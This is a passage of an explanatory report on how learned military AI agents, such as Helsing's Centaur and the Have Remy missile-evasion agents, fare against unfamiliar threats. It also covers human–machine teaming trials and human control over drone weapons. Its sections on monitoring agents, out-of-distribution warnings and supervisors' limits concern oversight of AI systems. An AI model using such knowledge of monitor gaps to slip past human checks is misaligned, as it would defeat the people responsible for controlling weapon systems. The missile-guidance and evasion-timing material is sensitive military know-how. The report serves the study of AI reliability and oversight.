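On the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D, which it tracked with sensor data. Accounts differ on who flew Centaur's aircraft, a Gripen E. Helsing says in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* that the aircraft handed control to Centaur while a safety pilot stood by, whereas Shephard Media reports that a pilot followed the agent's commands. Both may be partly right, because Breaking Defense reports that Centaur completed some manoeuvres itself and cued the pilot to fire.

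Saab's statement in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) says that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and even disabled command-and-control data to see how robust Centaur was. Removing information tests robustness more directly than the 2023 dogfights did, because the X-62A's agents received their opponent's position by data link in those fights. But Saab's description of the flight gives no scores with or without the data, so it does not show how much Centaur depended on them. The team also tried all these variations in a single flight against another Gripen, which left little time to repeat any of them.

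## Missile evasion: changing the threat an agent was trained to avoid

In autumn 2025, learned policies flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. The project, Have Remy, was a collaboration between the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division. Lockheed made it public in February 2026.

Homing missiles are useful for studying brittleness because many of them steer by short, known formulas. A researcher can change a missile's speed, agility or steering formula and keep everything else the same. The Have Remy tests examined whether learned evasion still works when it is moved from a simulator to a real jet. The published evidence on whether it still works against a different missile comes from simulations.

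### From simulation to live flight

The threat was a surface-to-air missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*. Students at the school defined the scenario and helped shape the training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training consisted of billions of simulated missions.

Skunk Works built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that this variation forces the agents to adapt. The best agents moved on to more faithful simulations. In the last stage before flight, students sat in the cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres planned for the real aircraft.

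At least five agents reached the live tests, which took about half a dozen flights. A two-person crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. A run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control. Lockheed counts more than 100 test points, which are individual planned runs.

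Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, right at the aircraft's limit, and never needed a pilot to intervene. The crew took over after every run, so this presumably means no run needed an unplanned takeover.

Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, mostly saw the aircraft manoeuvre as he expected, rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. At other times he did not recognise the technique. Wang recalled that, to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. It is unclear from the published accounts whether an odd manoeuvre like this exploits a real weakness in how missiles steer or only a flaw in the simulated missile.

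### Which missiles the agents faced

The public accounts of Have Remy do not name the types of missile used in training or give their range of speeds, turning limits or guidance rules. They also do not describe any test against a missile outside that range, whether more or less capable. Have Remy therefore provides no evidence about whether learned evasion works against a simpler missile.

The accounts also give no hit rates. Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a manager at Lockheed, told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether their training method could transfer an agent from simulation to real flight, and all three said it could. They said the goal was not to avoid every missile, since some scenarios left no way to escape.

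A hit rate would have been hard to interpret anyway. If the crews divided 100 runs evenly among five agents, each flew only 20, spread over several scenarios. The agents also changed during the tests. Autonomy Global reports that engineers updated the software almost overnight and flew again the next day, although The Aviationist noted that Lockheed's announcement did not say clearly whether the team had alternated between flying and retraining.

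Real evasion also involves decoys and jamming, as The Aviationist points out, whereas the accounts of Have Remy describe only manoeuvres.

The missile was simulated even in the flights with a real aircraft, so those flights could expose errors in the simulator's model of the F-16 but not in its model of the missile. This limit is hard to avoid because testing with live missiles would endanger the crew.

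### Comparing flight with simulation

Students also gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms, which Lockheed says assess how well an agent's real-world performance matches its performance in simulation. The company describes them in one line, and no public account explains how they work.

A check of this kind usually means replaying the flight. Engineers start the simulator from the recorded positions and speeds of the aircraft and the missile, let the agent fly, and measure the gap

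$$e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert$$

between the real aircraft's state $x_t$ and the simulated one's state $\hat{x}_t$ at each moment. Small errors accumulate, so a large gap late in a run may have a tiny cause early on. Restarting the simulator from the recorded state at every step, and predicting only the next step, shows where the two first diverge.

Engineers can also feed the recorded observations back into the agent's network. If it issues the same commands as it did in flight, the network is working as intended, and the mismatch comes from how the aircraft responded or what the sensors reported. Lockheed says its engineers could recreate in simulation what an agent had done in flight, and that this let them develop and test corrections within hours.

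Monitoring for differences between flight and simulation would not reveal that a missile is unfamiliar. If an agent loses to a slow missile in the same way in the simulator and in flight, the two runs match and the monitor detects nothing wrong. Catching this failure would require comparing the approaching missile with the missiles used in training. Gleave and colleagues came closer to this with their simulated robots, by testing for unusual activity inside the victim's network.

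### What the testers concluded about autonomy and teaming

In the published interviews, Wang, Wu and Beard draw no conclusion about full autonomy. Wang and Wu expect the method to help other projects, such as DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme. DARPA (2026) reports that by July 2026 the programme was testing an AI agent in flight on a modified F-16.

OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, told reporters that the evasion agent could fly an uncrewed aircraft or serve as a tool for a pilot. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the second use to the system that automatically pulls a fighter away from the ground when its pilot loses consciousness.

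According to Autonomy Global, Sanchez thinks that going straight to highly autonomous combat drones, without gradual training and a change of culture, is "highly unlikely" to succeed. His judgement is about how to develop the technology and win pilots' trust, and he doesn't attribute it to agents failing against unfamiliar missiles.

Lockheed Martin also presents the flights as an advance in human-machine teaming. Pilots helped shape the agents, and Sanchez says their feedback was overwhelmingly positive. But during each run, the agent did all the evading while the crew watched. Nobody has published a comparison with a pilot evading alone, or with a pilot and an agent sharing the task, so the flights don't show whether a team would survive more often.

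### How a homing missile steers

Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. Proportional navigation, a standard guidance rule, steers a missile onto such a course. The line of sight is the straight line from the missile to its target. Whenever this line rotates, the missile turns in proportion to the rate of rotation:

$$a_m = N\, V_c\, \dot{\lambda}.$$

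Here $a_m$ is the missile's sideways acceleration, $V_c$ is the speed at which the distance to the target shrinks, and $\dot{\lambda}$ is the rotation rate in radians per second. The constant $N$ sets how strongly the missile reacts. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) uses values between 3 and 5.

The same sideways movement rotates the line of sight faster when the missile is close. If the target moves across the line at speed $v$ and distance $R$, the rotation rate is about $v/R$. With $N = 4$, a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second and a sideways speed of 100 metres per second, the line rotates at 0.01 radians per second at 10 kilometres, and the missile has to pull about 4 g. At 1 kilometre, the rate is ten times higher and the missile has to pull about 41 g. A missile limited to 40 g can't quite follow, but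 one that can pull 50 g can.

An evader can therefore gain a lot by manoeuvring late, but it can't wait until the last moment, because an aircraft needs time to build up sideways speed.

Niu and colleagues' simulations show how much timing matters. They trained an F-16 policy to make hard turns as a missile closed in. It did best when the missile started 8 to 9 kilometres away and worse when it started at 12 kilometres, even though the policy then had more time. From 12 kilometres, the policy banked at once, so the aircraft was already tilted at about 85 degrees when the missile came within 8 kilometres. In separate tests at that distance, the aircraft was considerably more likely to survive if it started with level wings.

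The researchers therefore trained two more policies for longer distances, one to turn away from the missile and one to keep flying away from it. Both also speed up the aircraft. The hard-turning policy takes over at 8 kilometres.

### Why a different missile can defeat the same manoeuvre

Suppose an agent has learned a four-second manoeuvre that begins when the missile is 4 kilometres away. Against a missile closing at 1,000 metres per second, the manoeuvre ends just as the missile arrives. If the missile closes at half that speed, it is still 2 kilometres away when the manoeuvre ends, and it has another four seconds to correct its course.

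A slower missile also needs less acceleration to make the same correction. In the earlier calculation, halving the closing speed at 1 kilometre halves the required acceleration, from about 41 g to 20 g. A slower missile limited to 25 g could therefore hit an aircraft that would escape a faster missile limited to 40 g.

Slow missiles are dangerous to an agent that learned its timing from fast missiles and applies it to slow ones. They aren't more dangerous in general, because an evader that recognises a slow missile can use the extra time to get away or to delay its turn.

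The missile's guidance rule also matters. A missile using pure pursuit, one of the simplest rules, always points at the target's current position. A missile using proportional navigation in effect steers for the point where its path will meet the target's. A feint that shifts this meeting point can draw it into a wrong turn, but has less effect on a pure-pursuit missile, which does not lead its target. Similarly, in the invented two-threat example in the first section, manoeuvre A deceives a sensor that the simple missile does not carry.

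Some of the mathematics of evasion supports this emphasis on timing. In *bang-bang* evasion, the aircraft always turns as hard as possible, and the only choice is when to reverse direction. *Bang-Bang Evasion* (2025) describes a result by Turetsky and Shima that this form of evasion remains optimal even if the missile switches guidance rules during its flight. The missile's guidance rule therefore mainly affects when the aircraft should reverse. These results come from a simplified model in which both sides move in two dimensions.

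In earlier work that the paper also describes, Fonod and Shima had the evader identify the missile's guidance rule from a known library and then apply the matching evasion. This method resembles the selectors in the CAGE Challenges and shares their weakness, since the evader may choose the wrong response if the missile's rule is not in the library.

### Training on one guidance rule and testing on others

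Niu and colleagues trained their agents only against missiles using proportional navigation, but varied the missile's speed from 800 to 1,400 metres per second, its turning limit from 40 to 50 g, and $N$ from 3 to 5. Against missiles drawn from these ranges, the aircraft survived 80.89% of the time, compared with 34.14% for an earlier learned method and 3.34% for a steep turn, a classic pilot's manoeuvre.

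They then tested the agents against augmented proportional navigation, a rule that they had never met. It adds a term for the target's own sideways acceleration, $a_\perp$:

$$a_m = N\, V_c\, \dot{\lambda} + N' a_\perp,$$

where $N'$ sets the strength of the extra response. The missile now reacts to a turn directly, without waiting for the turn to rotate the line of sight. Survival fell to 75.63%. The missile hit about 28% more often than before, but the agents kept most of their advantage over the other methods. Niu and colleagues suggest that the augmented missile makes more of its correction early, which leaves it more turning capacity for the aircraft's last manoeuvre.

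The unfamiliar missile in this test was the more sophisticated of the two. Niu and colleagues did not test one that was slower than 800 metres per second or less agile than 40 g. They also did not train agents on a single fixed missile, so the test cannot show how much of the robustness came from varying the threat.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Missile Avoidance Algorithm for UAV Based on Multi-Head Attention Mechanism*, trained an evader on one missile and compared it with two other evaders. The aircraft was a drone that could also release up to 30 decoy flares. All three evaders used the same type of network, which received a sequence of past observations and so could, in principle, infer a missile's guidance rule from its movement.

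| Missiles in training | Survival at the end of training | Against other missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One, using proportional navigation with $N = 3$ | 68% | Drops significantly |
| One that learned alongside the evader | 81% | Copes, but less well than the third evader |
| A population of learned and scripted missiles | 94% | Stays high |

To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 tests of each evader against each of several missiles, which used proportional navigation with different constants, pure pursuit, or a rule meant to keep the line of sight from rotating. The paper plots survival against the direction of attack and gives no average for each missile. The percentages in the table don't measure transfer, because each evader had trained against different missiles.

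The first evader's performance fell significantly even when only the constant in the formula changed. Its memory was not enough to prevent this, because training against only one missile does not reward an agent for learning to tell missiles apart.

The third evader did well against all the missiles tested, including those using pure pursuit. The pure pursuit test is the closest either study comes to testing a simpler adversary. The paper lists scripted missiles using the other two rules among this evader's training opponents but doesn't mention pure pursuit, so that rule may have been new to the evader. But the third evader also used a different learning algorithm from the first, so it's hard to say how much of its advantage came from the variety of missiles in its training.

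Small drones show a similar pattern. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones trained against fixed, scripted opponents did very well against them, but drones trained by prioritised self-play, which favours the hardest past opponents, generalised better to unfamiliar opponents.

Hand-written pursuers can still be effective against evaders trained by self-play. *AgilePE* (2026) tested three simple guidance rules, including pure pursuit and proportional navigation, against such evaders. Pursuers scored by keeping the evader close and in view, and learned pursuers were only competitive with the simple rules. The study used two training runs per method, so small differences in its results mean little.

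### What randomising the threat can recover

Varying the missile in training can lead the agent to a manoeuvre that works reasonably well against many missiles. It can also teach the agent to recognise what kind of missile it is facing and respond accordingly. This is more valuable, because the agent doesn't have to give up performance against one missile to survive another.

Recognition depends on what the agent can observe. Niu and colleagues' policies receive the missile's current position and velocity, so they can respond directly to its speed. They don't receive its guidance rule or turning limit, and they have no memory of earlier observations from which to infer them. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* cites the lack of memory as one reason for the reverse failure, in which a drone trained to catch an agile target did badly against a hovering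 one. The drone could not infer from a single observation that the target was staying still.

An agent that can't tell which kind of missile it faces has to compromise between tactics suited to different missiles, and it may still fail against slow ones if they are rare in training. Training on a wider range of speeds doesn't fix this by itself, so the designer also has to check survival separately for each part of the range.

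Wider randomisation can also make a policy perform worse. The small interceptor aircraft described in the previous section trained with its physical properties varied by up to 30%, a figure its designers took from other work. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* reports that this much variation reduces the policy's performance, and that nobody knows whether the policy needed that much to fly successfully outside the simulator. To find out, the researchers suggest testing where a policy fails in real flight.

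## Trials comparing people, machines and teams of both

Two failures of US military software often come up in arguments against trusting machines alone. In one, a program that identifies targets was right only about 25% of the time after its sensor and viewing angle changed. In the other, US Marines got past a machine built to detect people, two of them by hiding under a cardboard box. Both programs only had to recognise things, not control anything, and little public information exists about either failure. In experiments, adding a person to catch the machine's mistakes, the remedy such failures suggest, sometimes works, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone.

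### Two failures of recognition

The first account rests on remarks by one Air Force general, Daniel Simpson. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported them, and Air & Space Forces Magazine covered the story in December 2021. The experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, and its accuracy was about 25%.

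The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its earlier accuracy. Only 25% of those answers were right. Simpson said the program had done well under the original conditions, but the article reports no figure from him, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and no opponent was trying to fool the program.

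The second account comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the detector belonged to a DARPA programme called Squad X. Business Insider reports that engineers spent six days training it with a team of Marines. Eight Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they approached under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind fir branches.

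HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that the detector had learned to recognise people walking, and that the story comes from a source the book calls "Phil". None of these reports gives the detector's success rate against people who walked up normally. The disguises were crude, but the Marines had helped to train the detector and were looking for ways to beat it. In that respect they were more like the researchers who searched for weaknesses in KataGo than like an intruder carrying a box by chance.

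A human guard would probably have immediately noticed a box with people giggling inside it, so the story is a good argument for adding a person. People might not have caught the target recogniser's errors, however, because the images may have looked ordinary to them.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people working with and without software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each event lasts about two weeks, and teams of programmers, mostly from companies, use that time to build tools for part of the battle managers' work.

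*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, which had five teams of programmers. Battle managers worked out which actions against a target were possible, permitted and desirable, first without the tools and then with them in similar scenarios. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

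Seven teams took part in the second round. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), they built tools to pick the best weapon for a given target. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third round, which also had seven teams and brought in Canadian and British personnel. This round called for complete plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft.

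In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH combined the three steps, using a different company's tool for each. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one task the week before and could now do five or six in that time.

| Round | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Identify possible actions | Baseline | Decisions 7 times faster, 3 times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
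| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds, similar accuracy |
| September 2025 | Produce full plans | 48% viable, in about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, in under a minute |
| May 2026 | All three steps | 1 task in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in that time, no error rate given |

Error rates matter more when tools are chained. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three will be right only 73% of the time. After MASH, Col. John Ohlund, who runs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data was still being analysed.

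Another DASH round followed in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In an article of the same title, Henley reports the researchers' view that a well-designed team can free up a battle manager's attention, but gives no error rates for this round either.

### Why good results and unusable plans are compatible

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who works on the same programme, gave a more cautious account of the second round than the official announcement did. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that might choose a weapon with an infrared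 sensor without accounting for cloud. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks.

His remarks are consistent with the announcement that the software was as accurate as people, because people also produce bad plans. In the third round, more than half of theirs were not viable. If a tool has the same error rate as a person but produces far more plans, it also produces far more bad ones.

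The Department of War reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain about 1,800 invalid solutions, and a person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check the batch. In practice, people would look only at the solutions the tool ranked highest, which helps if the ranking is good. But a tool that ignores cloud when generating a plan may also ignore it when ranking the plan.

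The 97% in the third round was the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund says that the company behind this tool had carefully reformatted the whole briefing package so that its software could read it. The simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second round, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

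The conditions were meant to be hard for the people. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems included protecting a drifting navy ship and investigating a strange radio signal. They had an hour, about 20 pages of new material, and unclassified substitutes for the data they normally use. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered facts under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. In this trial, the people did badly outside their training. The problems were also new to the software, but the briefing supplied the facts it needed.

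The published results do not show what a person adds to the best tool. They give the share of viable plans for the tool alone, 97%, but not the share after people had edited its proposals. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people did improve them. The published accounts also do not describe an enemy that looked for weaknesses in the software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

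### Teams against the better of the two

Outside the military, many experiments have measured all three: people alone, machines alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 of them from 2020 to 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s},$$

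where the $\bar{x}$ terms are average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This puts accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale.

Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or machines alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). A trial that compares a team only with unaided people, as the DASH rounds mostly did, can therefore make the team look successful even when the machine alone would have done better.

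Teams outperformed both people and machines working alone when the people were better than the machine (0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when it was the stronger partner (−0.54). Teams also did worse than the stronger partner alone on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better on tasks that involved creating something (0.19), though that gain could not be distinguished from zero.

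Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. The machine alone was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine's advice, four points worse than the machine alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, better than either people or the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice.

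In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 study for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. As before, teams beat people alone (0.53) but did worse than the better of the two (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a machine working alone. Teams did better when people and machines handled different parts of a task. The 2024 study could not settle this because it found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The new result is still a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

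### When the machine's accuracy collapses

These averages mostly describe machines working on familiar material. A person might be worth having for the rare occasion when the machine fails, even at some cost the rest of the time. Suppose a machine is right with probability $a$. A supervisor corrects a share $c$ of its errors but also spoils a share $w$ of its correct answers by overruling them. The team's accuracy is

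$$T = a(1 - w) + (1 - a)\,c,$$

so the supervisor helps only if

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1 - a}.$$

When the machine is right 90% of the time, a supervisor improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a given error as to spoil a given correct answer. When it is right 25% of the time, they need only be more than a third as likely. The table applies the formula to two invented supervisors.

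| Supervisor | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Team accuracy, machine at 90% | Team accuracy, machine at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 50% | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Trusting | 5% | 1% | 89.6% | 28.5% |

The sceptical supervisor lowers performance by four points in normal conditions but raises it by 35 when the machine fails. The trusting supervisor makes almost no difference in either case. The trusting supervisor would therefore rank higher in a trial under normal conditions, so testing only on familiar material can select the people who will be least useful in unfamiliar situations.

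The calculation assumes that supervisors behave the same way in both conditions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this assumption in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Participants received a machine's advice on whether defendants in two court datasets would reoffend, or on a person's profession based on a short biography. Some cases resembled the machine's training data and others did not. For example, a machine trained on older defendants might have to judge younger ones.

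On familiar cases, teams did worse than the machine alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, and teams occasionally did slightly better than the machine in the reoffending tasks. People working on those tasks were also less likely to accept wrong advice when the case was unfamiliar to the machine. This is direct evidence that people can partly compensate for a machine's failures on cases unlike those it was trained on, but the benefit was small.

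In the profession task, people agreed with the machine more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, although they presumably knew more about professions than about reoffending. So people do not necessarily rely on a machine less when it becomes less reliable. None of these tasks involved an opponent, and participants had time to think.

### Over-reliance and attempts to reduce it

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough. The habit is hard to break because it is reasonable when the machine is usually right. People can also rely on a machine too little. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

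Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to work. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* describes an experiment in which participants sorted geometric shapes and judged whether images were real or AI-generated, with advice that was sometimes wrong. An instruction to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. General suspicion can raise $w$ as well as $c$ in the formula, so a supervisor needs to know which advice to doubt.

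Experience may teach people this, but most experiments give them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024. The typical experiment had one session of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback.

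Teams tended to beat the better partner (0.30) when the machine explained its advice and people learned the outcome, though the uncertainty range included zero. Teams clearly did worse than the better partner (−0.31) when people received explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the machine was right. They found no experiment that varied only the feedback, so another difference between the studies could be the cause.

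If learning depends on feedback, combat is a poor place to learn. Banger, the pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, could change tactics between fights because he saw how each one ended and could try again. A battle manager may not find out for hours whether a plan was sound, and a pilot whose evasion system fails against an unfamiliar missile may not get a second attempt. Exercises can provide this feedback, but only on opponents their designers thought to include.

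A more direct approach is to tell people in advance where a machine is weak. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that this helped teams in a task where conditions keep changing, which is closer to flying than judging hotel reviews is. However, someone has to discover the weakness first. People used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues' adversary revealed that it could not defend its rings of stones.

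### Time to intervene

A person can correct a machine only if there is time. People often distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Officers do not always use the terms this way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a person on the loop as someone who makes some final decisions after the computer has sorted, ranked and sequenced the options. That person chooses from the computer's list and may never see an option it left out.

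A person has time to approve a plan for an air strike, at least if they look at only a few options, but not to approve each manoeuvre in close combat. A missile four kilometres away may arrive in four seconds. Within that time, a supervisor would have to notice the machine's mistake, think of a better manoeuvre and take control. For such tasks, people can realistically make most of their decisions beforehand, by choosing when to use an agent and setting limits that end a run automatically.

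More time does not always help. KataGo typically had more than a hundred moves to save its ring, but its estimate of its chances often did not fall until just before the capture. A supervisor relying on that estimate would have had no reason to look more closely, just as the target recogniser's 90% confidence would have reassured an analyst.

### Recognising what is unfamiliar to the machine

To know when to step in, a supervisor has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar to the machine. That is different from the situation seeming strange to the supervisor, although the two sometimes coincide. Anyone would notice a somersaulting Marine, for example, or a simulated goalkeeper wriggling on the ground.

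People often don't notice when an adversary is unfamiliar to a machine. A person can easily recognize a missile photographed from above, and so may not realize that the angle is new to the machine. The slowed-down attackers that defeated the Cardiff network defender did nothing new, and a human analyst might have seen only a quiet intruder. A pilot might even be reassured by a missile slower than any in the agent's training, and would then have little reason to take over. Simpler adversaries are especially easy to misjudge because people expect a machine that copes with difficult opponents to cope with easy ones.

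Strange behaviour by the machine is not a reliable sign of a mistake. The Have Remy agents sometimes evaded missiles in ways that a fighter pilot on the project did not recognise. A supervisor who took over whenever a manoeuvre looked odd would have interrupted useful manoeuvres as well as any mistakes.

A supervisor would therefore benefit from a separate warning when the current situation differs from those in the machine's training. The test of network activations on Gleave and colleagues' simulated robots was an attempt at such a warning, but it also flagged some ordinary opponents. Frequent false alarms would give supervisors reason to ignore the warning.

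People may have reasons to keep a supervisor who does not make the system more accurate. Kandul et al. (2023) came to doubt from their own results that people can control AI effectively in some contexts, but they point out that human control also serves to make someone accountable when a system causes avoidable harm. However, it is hard to blame a supervisor for missing an error if they weren't given the time or information to catch it.

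## How much control uncrewed combat aircraft are given

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that fly themselves but may not fire a missile until a person gives the order. Public evidence mostly points to reasons for this rule other than brittleness, although learned agents have often lost to unfamiliar opponents. DARPA planned for pilots and machines to fight together before the AlphaDogfight Trials had produced any results. The Air Force did not explain its rule on weapons when it restated it in July 2026.

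### A plan that came before the results

DARPA announced Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in May 2019, fifteen months before Falco beat an F-16 pilot in simulation. In the announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight*, DARPA said it wanted software to handle the split-second manoeuvres of a dogfight while a pilot directed several uncrewed aircraft.

DeMay and colleagues describe the Trials as a "risk-reduction effort" for ACE, whose stated goal was to increase trust in combat autonomy through dogfights in which people and machines fight together. The Trials were meant to find out whether software could learn to dogfight at close range, whether DARPA could attract companies from outside the traditional defence industry, and whether a new kind of programme could speed up development. None of these questions concerned how much control a machine should have. Losing to Zombie, the test opponent that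 flies straight and level, would have embarrassed a finalist's developers, but the plan already kept a pilot in charge.

Evidence of brittleness could still affect how the plan works out. DeMay and colleagues write that pilots will need to learn to trust their autonomous partners' abilities, and a pilot who has watched an agent fail against an unusual opponent will probably delegate less to it.

### What the software does and what people decide

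The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two models so far are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury (the Y marks a prototype). According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the Air Force awarded production contracts for both in June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

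In July 2026, a YFQ-44A became the first of these aircraft to fire a live missile. According to Anduril's account, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, the company's software received a target's track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

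The two statements are compatible if the person decides whether to fire and the aircraft handles the steps that follow. How much the software decides depends on how wide the parameters are. It has little to decide if the order is to shoot one tracked aircraft, but it would have to judge which aircraft are hostile if the order were to shoot any hostile aircraft in an area. Anduril's account of the July test fits the narrower order. The Air Force's release does not give the limits that a pilot could set in combat.

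The target was digital, so the missile had nothing physical to hit. The test showed that an aircraft could receive a person's order and launch a missile, but neither account describes a target that tried to escape. General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired at a digital target, in November. Trevithick notes that two foreign programmes have gone further. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 successfully engaged another later that month, though even a physical target drone is a poor substitute for an enemy pilot trying to survive.

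In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A from the air. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical directives, which the drone's software carried out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Collaborative Combat Aircraft had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but those fighters had not controlled them. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to command an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, in flight (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025).

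*FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two of Anduril's jets flew in formation over a Nevada test range on 26 October 2026 and carried out coordinated air combat manoeuvres under Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. According to an AI-written summary published with the article, an operator on the ground gave general instructions and did not have to guide the aircraft continuously. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the tactics as beyond visual range. Shield AI provided the account of the flight, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026).

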